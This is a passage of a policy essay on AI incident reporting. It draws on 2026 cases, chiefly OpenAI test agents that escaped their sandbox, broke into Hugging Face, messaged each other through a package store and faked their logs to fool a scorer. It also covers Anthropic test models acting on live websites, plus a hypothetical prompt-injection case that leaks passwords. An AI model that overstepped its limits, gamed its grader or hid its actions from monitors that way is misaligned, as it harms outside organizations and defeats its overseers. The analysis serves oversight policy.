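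OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over and filled with messages. In a training company's blog post, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds it hard to fit the event into the Act's definition, because the wiki was dormant and nobody was hurt. A Commission spokesman confirmed that the report had arrived but did not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the duty to report "without undue delay".

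Brussels received both reports because OpenAI was willing to report borderline cases. It had signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that read the Act narrowly could have chosen not to report the wiki incident, and perhaps not the Hugging Face one either.

### Slow detection and slow notice

Other incidents caused less damage than the Hugging Face break-in, but some took much longer to reach the people affected.

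| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | First outsider known to have heard from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19; identified the victim on July 20 | Hugging Face, July 20 |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | August | Australian government, September 10 |
| Three Anthropic models breach real organizations during hacking tests | Before July 30 | Before July 30 | The public, July 30, unless the organizations heard privately first |
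| An Anthropic test model files 20 visa applications on a live US government website | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | State Department, by early October |
| An Anthropic test model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Philadelphia police, early October |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about two months to discover the breach and another month to tell the government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologized and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A 72-hour deadline would have cut most of the month after discovery but would not have sped up the discovery itself, because such deadlines start when the company learns of the event.

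The false police tip followed a similar pattern. Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months, according to Hoefer, but Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of that time. Better monitoring would have helped the police more than a shorter reporting deadline. It might also have prevented most of the visa applications, since the model submitted one in May and the other 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them.

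None of these smaller incidents appears to have met the states' definition, which relies on deception. Anthropic's models reached the three organizations after a configuration mistake left supposedly isolated test machines connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An agent does not need to deceive anyone to leave a sandbox that is already connected to the internet. Oddly, a developer with a badly secured test may therefore be less likely to have a reportable incident than one whose agent has to use deception to get out.

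Google's Gemini also hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. State laws require the developer to report, but the laboratory may be the first to know. A complete rule would require the laboratory to tell the developer immediately, and either of them to warn the attacked companies.

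### The organization that was attacked

If a developer's model attacks an organization, the state laws and the EU's rules, like the plan by Kolt and colleagues, do not clearly require the developer to tell that organization.

On July 16, Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it was assessing whether the intruders had reached customer data. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, which might reasonably have suspected a criminal gang at that point.

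Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack data, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI had records of the attack from the agents' side, which could have helped Hugging Face check what the agents had copied, which login details they had used and whether any of those login details were still active.

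Ordinary data-breach laws do not solve this problem. California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but the victim has to explain an attack that the developer may understand better. Hugging Face, for example, could tell its customers only what it had worked out.

A developer needs to notify an attacked organization sooner than it reports to a regulator, and the notice can be much shorter. Within 24 hours of suspecting that its agent has entered somebody's system, the developer could send the organization's security staff the times, the accounts and machines involved, what the agent took or changed, and whether it has stopped. Uncertain details can follow. The developer should try to reach a person who can act, since an urgent warning may sit unread in a public inbox. If it cannot identify the system's owner, the national cybersecurity agency may be able to help.

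Such notices might have been useful even before the July break-in. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs found and used several Hugging Face login tokens that other people had accidentally exposed online. In July, another agent found 14 sets of exposed login details in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. If OpenAI had noticed the earlier activity and warned Hugging Face, the platform could have searched for exposed tokens and cancelled them. However, OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected with the later attack, and the agents might have found another way in.

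Officials still need to be sent their own report. An attacked company may prefer to keep an incident quiet, and it cannot tell whether the same model has attacked anyone else. OpenAI's agents had also used exposed login details from other online services, and Hugging Face might not have known this.

### Whether GovAI's repairs would have worked

GovAI makes seven recommendations for closing these gaps. The table compares them with what happened in 2026.

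| Recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials could have learned of the attacks inside OpenAI's network before the Hugging Face break-in |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Developers could not have treated most of these events as private research matters |
| Require independent investigations of serious events | Investigators could have examined how OpenAI responded to its warnings, which its outside review left out |
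| Make agents easier to trace to their developers | Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators could have relied on complete records of the agents' actions |
| Pilot a safe harbour, a legal promise that protects honest reporters | OpenAI might have warned Australia before finishing its own investigation |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Officials could have questioned OpenAI's repairs after the July 5 discovery |

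Requiring reports of near misses would have made the largest difference to when officials learned of the problem, but only with a short deadline. If the duty to report had begun with the alert on June 27, a 72-hour deadline would have ended on June 30, 11 days before the break-in began, while California's 15-day deadline would have ended on July 12, during the break-in. If the duty had begun only on July 5, when responders found that somebody had taken over the internal service, the 72 hours would have ended on July 8, the day agents reached the internet again.

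The June events show why the definition of a near miss matters. The later break-in had not happened yet, so for Hugging Face they were a near miss. But the agents had already defeated OpenAI's controls. Under the voluntary federal practices published in October, this would probably count as a full "control incident", which, as Hoefer notes, does not require harm outside the company. A rule that required reports of harmful incidents and near misses might still not have covered the June events if it defined a near miss as a failed attack.

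An early report might not have stopped the break-in. OpenAI's staff knew more on June 27 than any official would have, and they let the test continue. California's office might not have been able to stop it. The report might still have helped, because someone senior at OpenAI would have had to read and approve a description of agents exchanging messages and attacking the company's network. That might have drawn attention to the pattern before testing resumed on July 7.

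Extending the reporting rules to training and internal use would achieve little in California unless the harm threshold were also lowered, because SB 53 already covers some incidents during internal use. In the EU, covering internal models would help if a developer argued that the AI Act didn't cover an unreleased prototype.

A company could make its agents traceable by requiring them to identify themselves whenever they contact a website, but an agent using somebody else's login details may not do so. Developers could trace attacks more reliably by keeping records of their agents' outgoing traffic and searching them when an unexplained attack becomes public. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16, but OpenAI took another four days to realize that its own agents were responsible.

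The case for specifying which data to preserve is simpler, because requests for information are useful only if the records still exist. OpenAI says it preserved the compromised service's storage when it took the service offline on July 5. Another company might have wiped everything to restart its tests. Fifteen states later joined a coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

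A duty to plan repairs would have exposed a weakness in OpenAI's response. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering the compromise. The next day, agents found a different way to exchange messages and reach the internet. An expert reading the repair plan could have asked what would happen if the agents found another flaw in the same service.

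### A trigger based on what officials would learn

Arnold and Llerena propose a broader trigger for reporting. Developers would report information likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of AI risks, even without proof of deception or loss of control. Such information could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in a dangerous field such as hacking, or evidence that safety and security measures had failed.

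Each case above would probably qualify on at least one ground. The Hugging Face break-in was unexpected, showed advanced hacking ability and revealed failures in OpenAI's security. The visa applications took little skill, but officials would have wanted to know that a model given a broken practice form might look for the real one. Arnold and Llerena would keep theft of model weights and loss of control on the list whether or not they caused harm, which would also cover the hypothetical theft that state law misses.

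The weakness of this trigger is that the developer has to judge what would surprise somebody else. A company that has lost control of its agents 80 times may honestly consider the next case routine, while officials who have heard of only three would find it alarming. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency power to refine the rules as it learns which events matter. The agency could, for instance, publish examples, and it could stop requiring individual reports of a type of event once that type was well understood.

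They also suggest a company could send a short notice first and a fuller account after containing the problem. The account should explain how difficult the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how the company detected the incident and whether any harm is continuing. For incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, they think the deadline for reporting to officials could be fairly relaxed. That would be reasonable for a regulator studying the causes, but the company should still tell the attacked organization immediately.

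### Whether the real problem was poor test security

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the break-ins resulted from the companies' faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the companies, and that long-standing cybersecurity standards could have prevented these failures. If so, lawmakers might achieve more by requiring safe tests than by collecting reports after unsafe ones.

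The evidence partly supports Thallam. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI gave many agents the same login details for an internal service and let its test continue after an alert. Bonta similarly blames OpenAI's culture, calling the break-in a "predictable result", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

But the agents at OpenAI also used flaws unknown to the software's maker, so installing every available update would not have been enough. Good security design assumes that any one barrier may fail and adds others behind it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) as of security. That explanation is convenient for OpenAI because it makes the incident look like an unsolved research problem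 that all developers share. It is still plausible, because a better-behaved agent would have stopped when it found that it could not complete the task as instructed.

Thallam accepts that Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting system, and the argument bears more on what reports should cover than on whether to require them. If test security was the main failure, reports should state whether the test network had a route to the internet, who checked it, which login details the agents shared and who had authority to stop the test. An official could compare these answers with existing standards without having to decide whether an agent meant to deceive anyone.

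### How to avoid too many reports

A stronger objection to reporting near misses is that officials might receive more reports than they could use. Models often try to cheat on difficult tests. If every failed attempt counted as a near miss, an agency could receive thousands of reports a week and overlook an important one. Writing the reports would also take time that engineers could have spent improving security.

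The number of more serious events looks manageable. If six developers each lost control of agents 80 times a year, a rough estimate based on the figure in California's complaint, an agency would receive 480 reports a year, or about nine a week. A small specialist team could read those, although companies might find more events once they started looking properly.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and discusses how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can serve different purposes. A law could require developers to file an individual report each time an AI agent leaves its permitted environment, takes control of a system it was only supposed to use, or acts against an outside organization without permission. Developers could report failed attempts as quarterly totals and volunteer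 details of unusual ones.

Under this rule, an OpenAI agent's unsuccessful attempt to reach the internet on May 8 would have appeared only in a quarterly total. The successful attempt on May 26 would have required a short notice, and the takeover of the internal service in June a full report. Anthropic could have covered its 20 visa applications in two reports, one for May and one for August, provided it noticed them.

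## What can other developers and independent experts be given?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took advantage of a setup that other developers may share. OpenAI let its test agents install software from a common store called Artifactory. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the break-in with Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the store's makers did not explicitly design it to keep users apart. An agent with permission only to install packages could therefore create folders there and use them to leave messages for other agents.

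A developer that reads this can check its own package store the same afternoon, without having a map of OpenAI's network or knowing how OpenAI trained the model. The table applies the same approach to other events.

| Event | What a rival could use | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody attacks a developer | Network addresses, malicious files and the behaviour of the accounts involved | Customers' names, and any route that is still open |
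| A developer finds a flaw in shared software | The product, the version and a temporary protection, once the maintainer knows | Working attack code, and where the developer runs the product |
| A safeguard fails | The type of trick, how staff noticed it and what stopped it | The model's architecture and training methods |
| An agent escapes from a test | The kind of route, the task it had and the early warning signs | The layout of the network that holds the weights |

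The last row matters most after 2026. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, in which the flaw they had to exploit did not allow an attack, and these agents began looking for ways to cheat. Other companies that use the same test, ExploitGym, would want to know which tasks are broken, and that agents learned to make their logs show a different command from the one they ran. METR found small fakes of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so a company that monitors its agents through similar logs should test whether the trick works on its own system.

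### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

A channel for such warnings already exists. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information with each other, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to access a model without permission; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking or at acting without human help.

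A theft of model weights would fit the second category. An agent's attack on an outside company fits less clearly, although a member could share it as evidence of a dangerous capability. Members can choose not to share information about either. The Forum also distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, which usually goes only from a company to an authority.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. But the update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members exchanged or whether any arrived in time to prevent an attack.

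There is some outside evidence that members use the Forum. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were using it to detect adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model against the competitor's rules. Distillation costs all three companies money, so they had a clear reason to cooperate. It is harder to know whether a member would warn its rivals about an embarrassing failure of its own. The Forum could make this easier to judge by publishing yearly counts of warnings, the typical delay before members sent them, and how many led another member to change something.

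### The government's planned sharing centre

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body through which companies warn each other about attacks. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI security. It assigned the task of setting up the ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber director, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

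Progress on the new centre has been slow. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened since. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, argues against building a new one. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, but Meserole, the Forum's director, also prefers existing channels.

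The best reason for involving ISACs, existing or new, is that their members include hospitals, banks and utilities. The Forum can tell Google about a new kind of attack by AI agents, but none of its members run a water system.

### Who reciprocity leaves out

Reciprocity, under which only contributors receive reports, works reasonably well among six large companies because each has a security team that finds things worth sharing. A startup with 40 employees might use the same package store as OpenAI and face the same danger, but have nobody watching for attacks. It would then have nothing to contribute and would receive no reports.

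The Forum's agreement excludes it anyway. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the Forum's members include no startups or smaller companies, nor Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (xAI). In its February update, the Forum said it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

Smaller companies also worry about who makes the rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are modelling the body on the self-regulator of American brokers. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, argues that the leaders' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead, according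 to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). His complaint would be stronger if the same three companies also controlled who received security warnings.

It is harder to decide what to share with foreign developers. American companies would be foolish to send Chinese companies their methods for detecting distillation, since a White House official has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using distillation to copy an Anthropic model. But a foreign developer's agent can attack an American hospital as easily as a domestic developer's can, and warning every developer that agents can use a package store to communicate would give away very little.

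Sharing could therefore work at two levels. All developers would get short warnings to help them protect themselves, whether or not they had contributed. Those that contribute and can store sensitive files securely would also get the technical detail. This would keep most of the reward for contributing and add a security condition that Kolt and colleagues did not set for developers.

### The antitrust concern

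Lawyers at AI companies worry that talking to competitors about security could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

Suppose one developer tells another, "This jailbreak works on our model, and here is the filter that stops it." Neither company learns anything about the other's prices or plans. If the first adds, "We are holding our next model back until March to fix it," the second learns that it won't face a new model from the first until then. A court could see an agreement to delay a release as a limit on output.

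Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this risk could deter even cooperation that plainly benefits the public. As an example, a Just Security article cites Meserole's testimony that the Forum's members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. The article also describes in-house lawyers who will not let researchers contact their counterparts directly, and official reviews that take months. Its authors helped shape a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in making the problem look serious, but the testimony supports them.

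The Justice Department and the FTC added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They had already withdrawn healthcare policies that protected some information sharing, and they invited comments on new guidelines until April 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026).

Most officials think the fear of antitrust liability is exaggerated. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threats. That statement covered technical data such as signs of an attack, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, and does not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet any developer with a concern, but FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption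 "sure sounds like moat-digging".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a limited antitrust waiver for the companies' safety talks, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, considers one unnecessary, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

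That lawsuit concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of malicious network addresses. It still shows the limits of official reassurance, because private citizens can sue too. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed a law to protect good-faith security cooperation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a September report that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill.

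Narrow technical warnings are probably already legal. Companies can reduce the legal risk further by leaving the warnings to security staff who do not know the release schedule, and by keeping any discussion of slowing AI development in a separate meeting with separate lawyers.

### What each kind of expert needs

Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to sharing information with independent experts, because they do not sell competing models. Kolt and colleagues would give all independent experts the same categories of information, but what experts need depends on their jobs. Someone who tests a model before release, for example, does not need a list of the company's forgotten accounts.

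| Role | What the expert needs | What the expert can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator before release | The exact version of the model, with safeguards on and off, and enough computing power to test it properly | Network maps and unfixed flaws in the company's systems |
| Security auditor | The full safety framework, penetration-test reports, access records and interviews with staff | Training methods, and a copy of the weights |
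| Investigator after an incident | Complete logs, the agents' reasoning, responders' messages and the repair plan | Records of unrelated models and customers |
| Finder of flaws from outside | A contact who answers, and a date for the fix | Internal files |

Each role gets less information than Kolt and colleagues propose on some subjects and more on others. For example, an auditor gets the list of known vulnerabilities, which their plan would not provide, because it is hard to audit a company's security without it.

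### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best public example of outside experts' access. METR and Redwood published a joint report on August 26, 2026. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked at OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, so both organizations had the same access.

OpenAI originally planned for the researchers to visit for two days at the end of July. After their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back in early August. Their second report pointed out gaps in the transcripts, and OpenAI invited them again in mid-August and supplied a fuller set. In total, they spent six days there and received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

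This let them learn things that a short incident report would have left out. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The joint report, which Redwood Research also published, found that at least a fifth of the agents studied were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people. That detail is directly relevant to whether the agents deceived their developer, which is the deciding question under California's law. An official could hardly have answered that question without reading the agents' reasoning.

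OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could examine, June 26 to July 13, whereas an airline does not normally choose which part of a flight crash investigators may study. Almost all the transcripts the researchers read were from July 7 or later. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents in training, so the researchers could not judge why staff let the hacking test continue after the June alert, or whether the repairs would work.

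The material also had limits. The researchers did not have every message, and they had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so the two documents published that day confirm each other less than a reader might assume.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public one. In return, the researchers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the report didn't disclose, and they wrote that it had not. They also admitted that wanting developers to keep inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting choices,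 though they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI also had outside help from the security company CrowdStrike, which checked OpenAI's main findings and helped identify improvements, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. CrowdStrike was acting as OpenAI's adviser, so its work makes OpenAI's account more credible but not independent.

According to The Decoder, METR has since argued for investigations that go further, examining whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address that cause. METR expects these to take weeks or months and to follow a narrower inquiry that establishes the basic facts. The case supports that order, since the investigators had to return twice just to obtain a reasonably complete set of records.

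### Audits, registers and embedded evaluators

A legal duty could stop developers from choosing the questions. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would send incident reports to the Commerce Department, includes two kinds of outside check, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

The first is a yearly audit of whether a large developer has complied with its own safety framework and the act. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years. The developer would publish a redacted audit report. An audit can reveal that a company broke a promise to limit access to its model weights. It is less likely to reveal that a company promised too little, though the act would also set minimum requirements for frameworks.

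The second check addresses that weakness. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization would judge whether their protections are good enough, and could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

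METR and Redwood had neither that access nor that duty. But the verifier would have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a much vaguer question than whether a former employee's account still works. The act also sets about as high a threshold for a catastrophe as California's law does, so a verifier might find an agent preparing to attack one small hospital and have no duty to refer it.

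Illinois's SB 315 also relies on independent audits. California has instead pursued a register of AI auditors, which can help developers find an auditor and help officials track complaints. The register's value depends on its conditions for entry, because a firm can know how to fill in a compliance checklist and still miss a way for an attacker to reach the model weights. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for assessing developers, so a shortage of competent auditors may be as much of a problem as the rules.

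A third arrangement would place outside evaluators such as METR inside developers and give them continuing, employee-like access to systems, training and safety practices. Amodei proposed this in September, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic committed to it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would bring in evaluators too.

Unlike an investigator, an embedded evaluator would already be there when something went wrong. On June 27, the evaluator could have asked why agents were probing OpenAI's research network and why the test was still running, whereas a yearly auditor would have arrived months too late to ask.

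The promise's usefulness depends on its terms, which a developer could write in very different ways. An evaluator who can read the incident team's messages will learn much more than one who attends a weekly briefing. The evaluator also needs permission to warn a government agency without asking the developer first. Since the arrangement is voluntary, a developer could end it after an unwelcome warning. A law like the FRONTIER Act could make the access permanent, but the developer's staff would still have to make it work day to day.

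### When to trust an expert

A small non-profit probably cannot defend itself against a foreign intelligence service, so it should usually examine the most dangerous records on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did for much of their work. "Employee-like" access should not include the ability to copy the model weights, which most employees should not have either.

Paying outside experts is more awkward. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. This is a reasonable policy, since the access was used for the investigation. But a developer that provides the computing power can slow the work by providing less. The FRONTIER Act would have developers hire their own verifiers, who might go easy on a client to keep the contract. The GAO, Congress's audit office, would report each year on verifiers' independence, but this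 could expose the problem only after it had developed. It would be safer for developers to pay into a common fund and for the agency to assign the verifier.

Experts must also be free to publish unfavorable findings. Developers have good reasons to redact details of an unfixed vulnerability, but not a finding that managers ignored an alert. The METR report suggests a practical rule in which the developer may redact material and the expert states publicly whether the redactions affect the conclusions. An agency that holds the unredacted version could settle disputes.

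Security clearance matters in fewer cases. METR and Redwood worked from company records and needed no state secrets to explain the agents' behaviour. But if a foreign government had stolen the weights, some of the evidence might be classified, and investigators without clearance could not see it. Getting cleared can take months, so the government would need to clear a few experts in advance. Those experts would need official permission to publish what they learned from classified material, so they should not be the only outsiders who investigate.

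### Reports from outside

Developers also need information from people who have no access at all. Suppose a doctoral student discovers that a sentence hidden in a web page makes coding agents from four companies send out their users' passwords. She has to find the right contact at each company, and each company may assume the problem lies with the others. She cannot use the Forum's channel because she is not a member.

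When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies. It could also accept reports from outsiders, confirm them, and pass them to every affected developer, including non-members.

A bill before Congress, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would make it easier to report and track AI flaws voluntarily, according to Crowell & Moring. Representative Deborah Ross sponsored it. Voluntary reporting makes sense here because nobody can require outsiders to look for flaws. The student would still deserve a prompt reply, a list of the affected versions and a date after which she may publish.

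Tracking may be the more valuable half. When a software maker repairs a line of code, the repair usually stays in the next version. But when a developer trains its model to ignore the student's sentence, a slightly different sentence may still work, or the old one may work again after the next round of training. A shared record of the original attack and the versions it affected would let somebody test whether the attack works on each new model.

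## What harm can reporting do, and which protections limit it?

A shared record of working jailbreaks would also help attackers who obtained it, as would many of the reports developers might send to government. Reporting can also expose companies to lawsuits and discourage them from testing their models. Kolt and colleagues list obstacles to their plan and suggest ways around most of them.

| Obstacle | Suggested remedy |
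|---|---|
| Competitors could learn trade secrets | Differential disclosure |
| Reports of failures could damage a developer's reputation | Removing developers' names before competitors and experts see the reports |
| Reports could expose a developer to legal claims | A safe harbour |
| A duty to disclose test results could discourage testing | None specifically |
| A developer may not take part unless its competitors do | A joint promise, possibly backed by deposits |
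| Developers may lack the staff or money to prepare reports | Government help |
| Reports may be false or incomplete | Legal penalties and independent auditors |
| Attackers could steal the reports, or recipients could misuse them | Secure channels, and recipients with strong security |
| Recipients may be unable to protect, analyse or act on the reports | Public funding |

The deposits look least promising. Each developer would pay in advance and get its money back in instalments for taking part in good faith. Someone would have to judge whether it had done so, and the deposit would have to be very large to matter to a company with revenue in the tens of billions. A law that applies to every frontier developer would be a simpler way to reassure each of them that its competitors will report too.

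### Break-ins at the recipient

In January 2024, an intruder broke into a system where CISA kept security reports from chemical plants. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the reports covered the quantities of dangerous chemicals at each site, the site's weaknesses, and its barriers, alarms and cybersecurity controls. The system also held personal details of people the government had checked for links to terrorism. An archive of AI developers' data-centre sites, known vulnerabilities and security plans would be a similar target.

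The intruder got in through an Ivanti remote-access device and installed a web shell, a program for running commands on a machine over the internet. Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* reports that the intruder may have combined several zero-days, so even an agency that installed every update promptly could have been breached. CISA found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the device or taken any data. CISA had encrypted the reports, and the intruder could not reach the keys. The agency still classed the event as a "major incident" because of the number of people and organizations whose data had been at risk.

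Encryption probably prevented a much worse outcome, and any agency that receives developers' reports should use it. But it protects files only until somebody opens them, so an intruder who takes over an analyst's account can read whatever the analyst can.

Deleting old reports would also have limited the harm. CISA (2024) told the plants that the affected submissions dated from June 2007 to July 2023, when the chemical programme expired. The agency was therefore still holding 16 years of reports half a year after the programme ended. If an AI developer filed a vulnerability list every quarter, an agency that kept every list would hold 64 after 16 years, while one that deleted each list after a year would hold four.

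Deleting old findings makes it harder for officials to notice when a company keeps making the same mistake. Officials could keep a line stating, for example, that testers got in through a forgotten account and that the developer closed the account in March, and delete the description of the route they took.

CISA was also slow to warn the plants. Its letter is dated June 20, nearly five months after the intrusion, and The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* notes that journalists had already reported the attack in March. The agency had never collected contact details for the people it had vetted, so it had to ask the plants to pass the warning on. If hackers stole a list that included a developer's unfixed flaw, the developer would need to know within hours. A reporting law that sets deadlines for developers should therefore also set one for the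 recipient to tell them about a break-in.

Another option is to leave the most dangerous documents with the developer. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing government inspectors inside AI companies, as regulators do at nuclear plants, and interviewing employees regularly. An inspector could read a penetration-test report on the developer's premises and send the agency only a conclusion. This creates no extra copy to steal, although the developer's network may be no safer than the agency's. Interviews may also reveal problems that nobody has written down.

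Officials could no longer search every developer's software list on the day a flaw becomes public. They would have to ask each inspector or company instead, which is slower but manageable with a dozen developers. Inspectors who spend years at one company may also become too friendly with its staff, so the agency would need to rotate them.

A central archive could still hold each developer's RAND security level, which would be of little use to a thief. The evidence for that level could stay at the company, where inspectors could read it.

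### Tests that nobody runs

Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Suppose a penetration test costs $300,000 and has a 50% chance of finding a route to the model weights. Reporting such a finding would cost the developer $2 million in legal fees and lost business. The test's expected cost is then $1.3 million ($300,000 + 0.5 × $2 million). If the duty to report arises only when a test finds something, the developer can avoid the whole cost by not testing.

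If the law requires the test every six months and a report whatever the result, the developer has to spend the $300,000 anyway. It can reduce the other $1 million by closing routes before the testers arrive, which is what the public wants, but also by hiring bad testers or giving them two days. The law therefore has to set minimum standards for the testers' independence, time and starting access, as well as the number of tests.

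Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in rules that require reports only when a company conducts a risk assessment but set no minimum for the assessment. California's confidential summaries of internal risk are similar, since a developer that assesses less has less to send. A state could address this by listing a few questions every assessment must answer, such as whether an unreleased model can reach the systems that hold the weights.

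Reporting deadlines can also discourage monitoring. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident never starts for a company that doesn't look for incidents. The law could instead start the deadline when the developer should have known, but officials would then have to decide what a competent company would have noticed. An aviation scheme that AI policy writers often cite as a model already uses such a test.

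### What aviation protects

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report mistakes and hazards in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the program, but the reports go to NASA because NASA has no power to punish pilots. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites anyone who uses the national airspace to take part.

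An analyst at NASA reads each aviation safety report and removes the names of people and companies, along with anything else that could identify the reporter (NASA, 2023). Specialists then study the events, and NASA alerts organizations that can deal with the hazard. The FAA promises not to use the reports in enforcement.

The scheme also offers a limited waiver of penalties. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years. The person must also have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they "became aware or should have been aware" of it. Neither the waiver nor the promise of confidentiality covers accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of these with the reporter's name attached.

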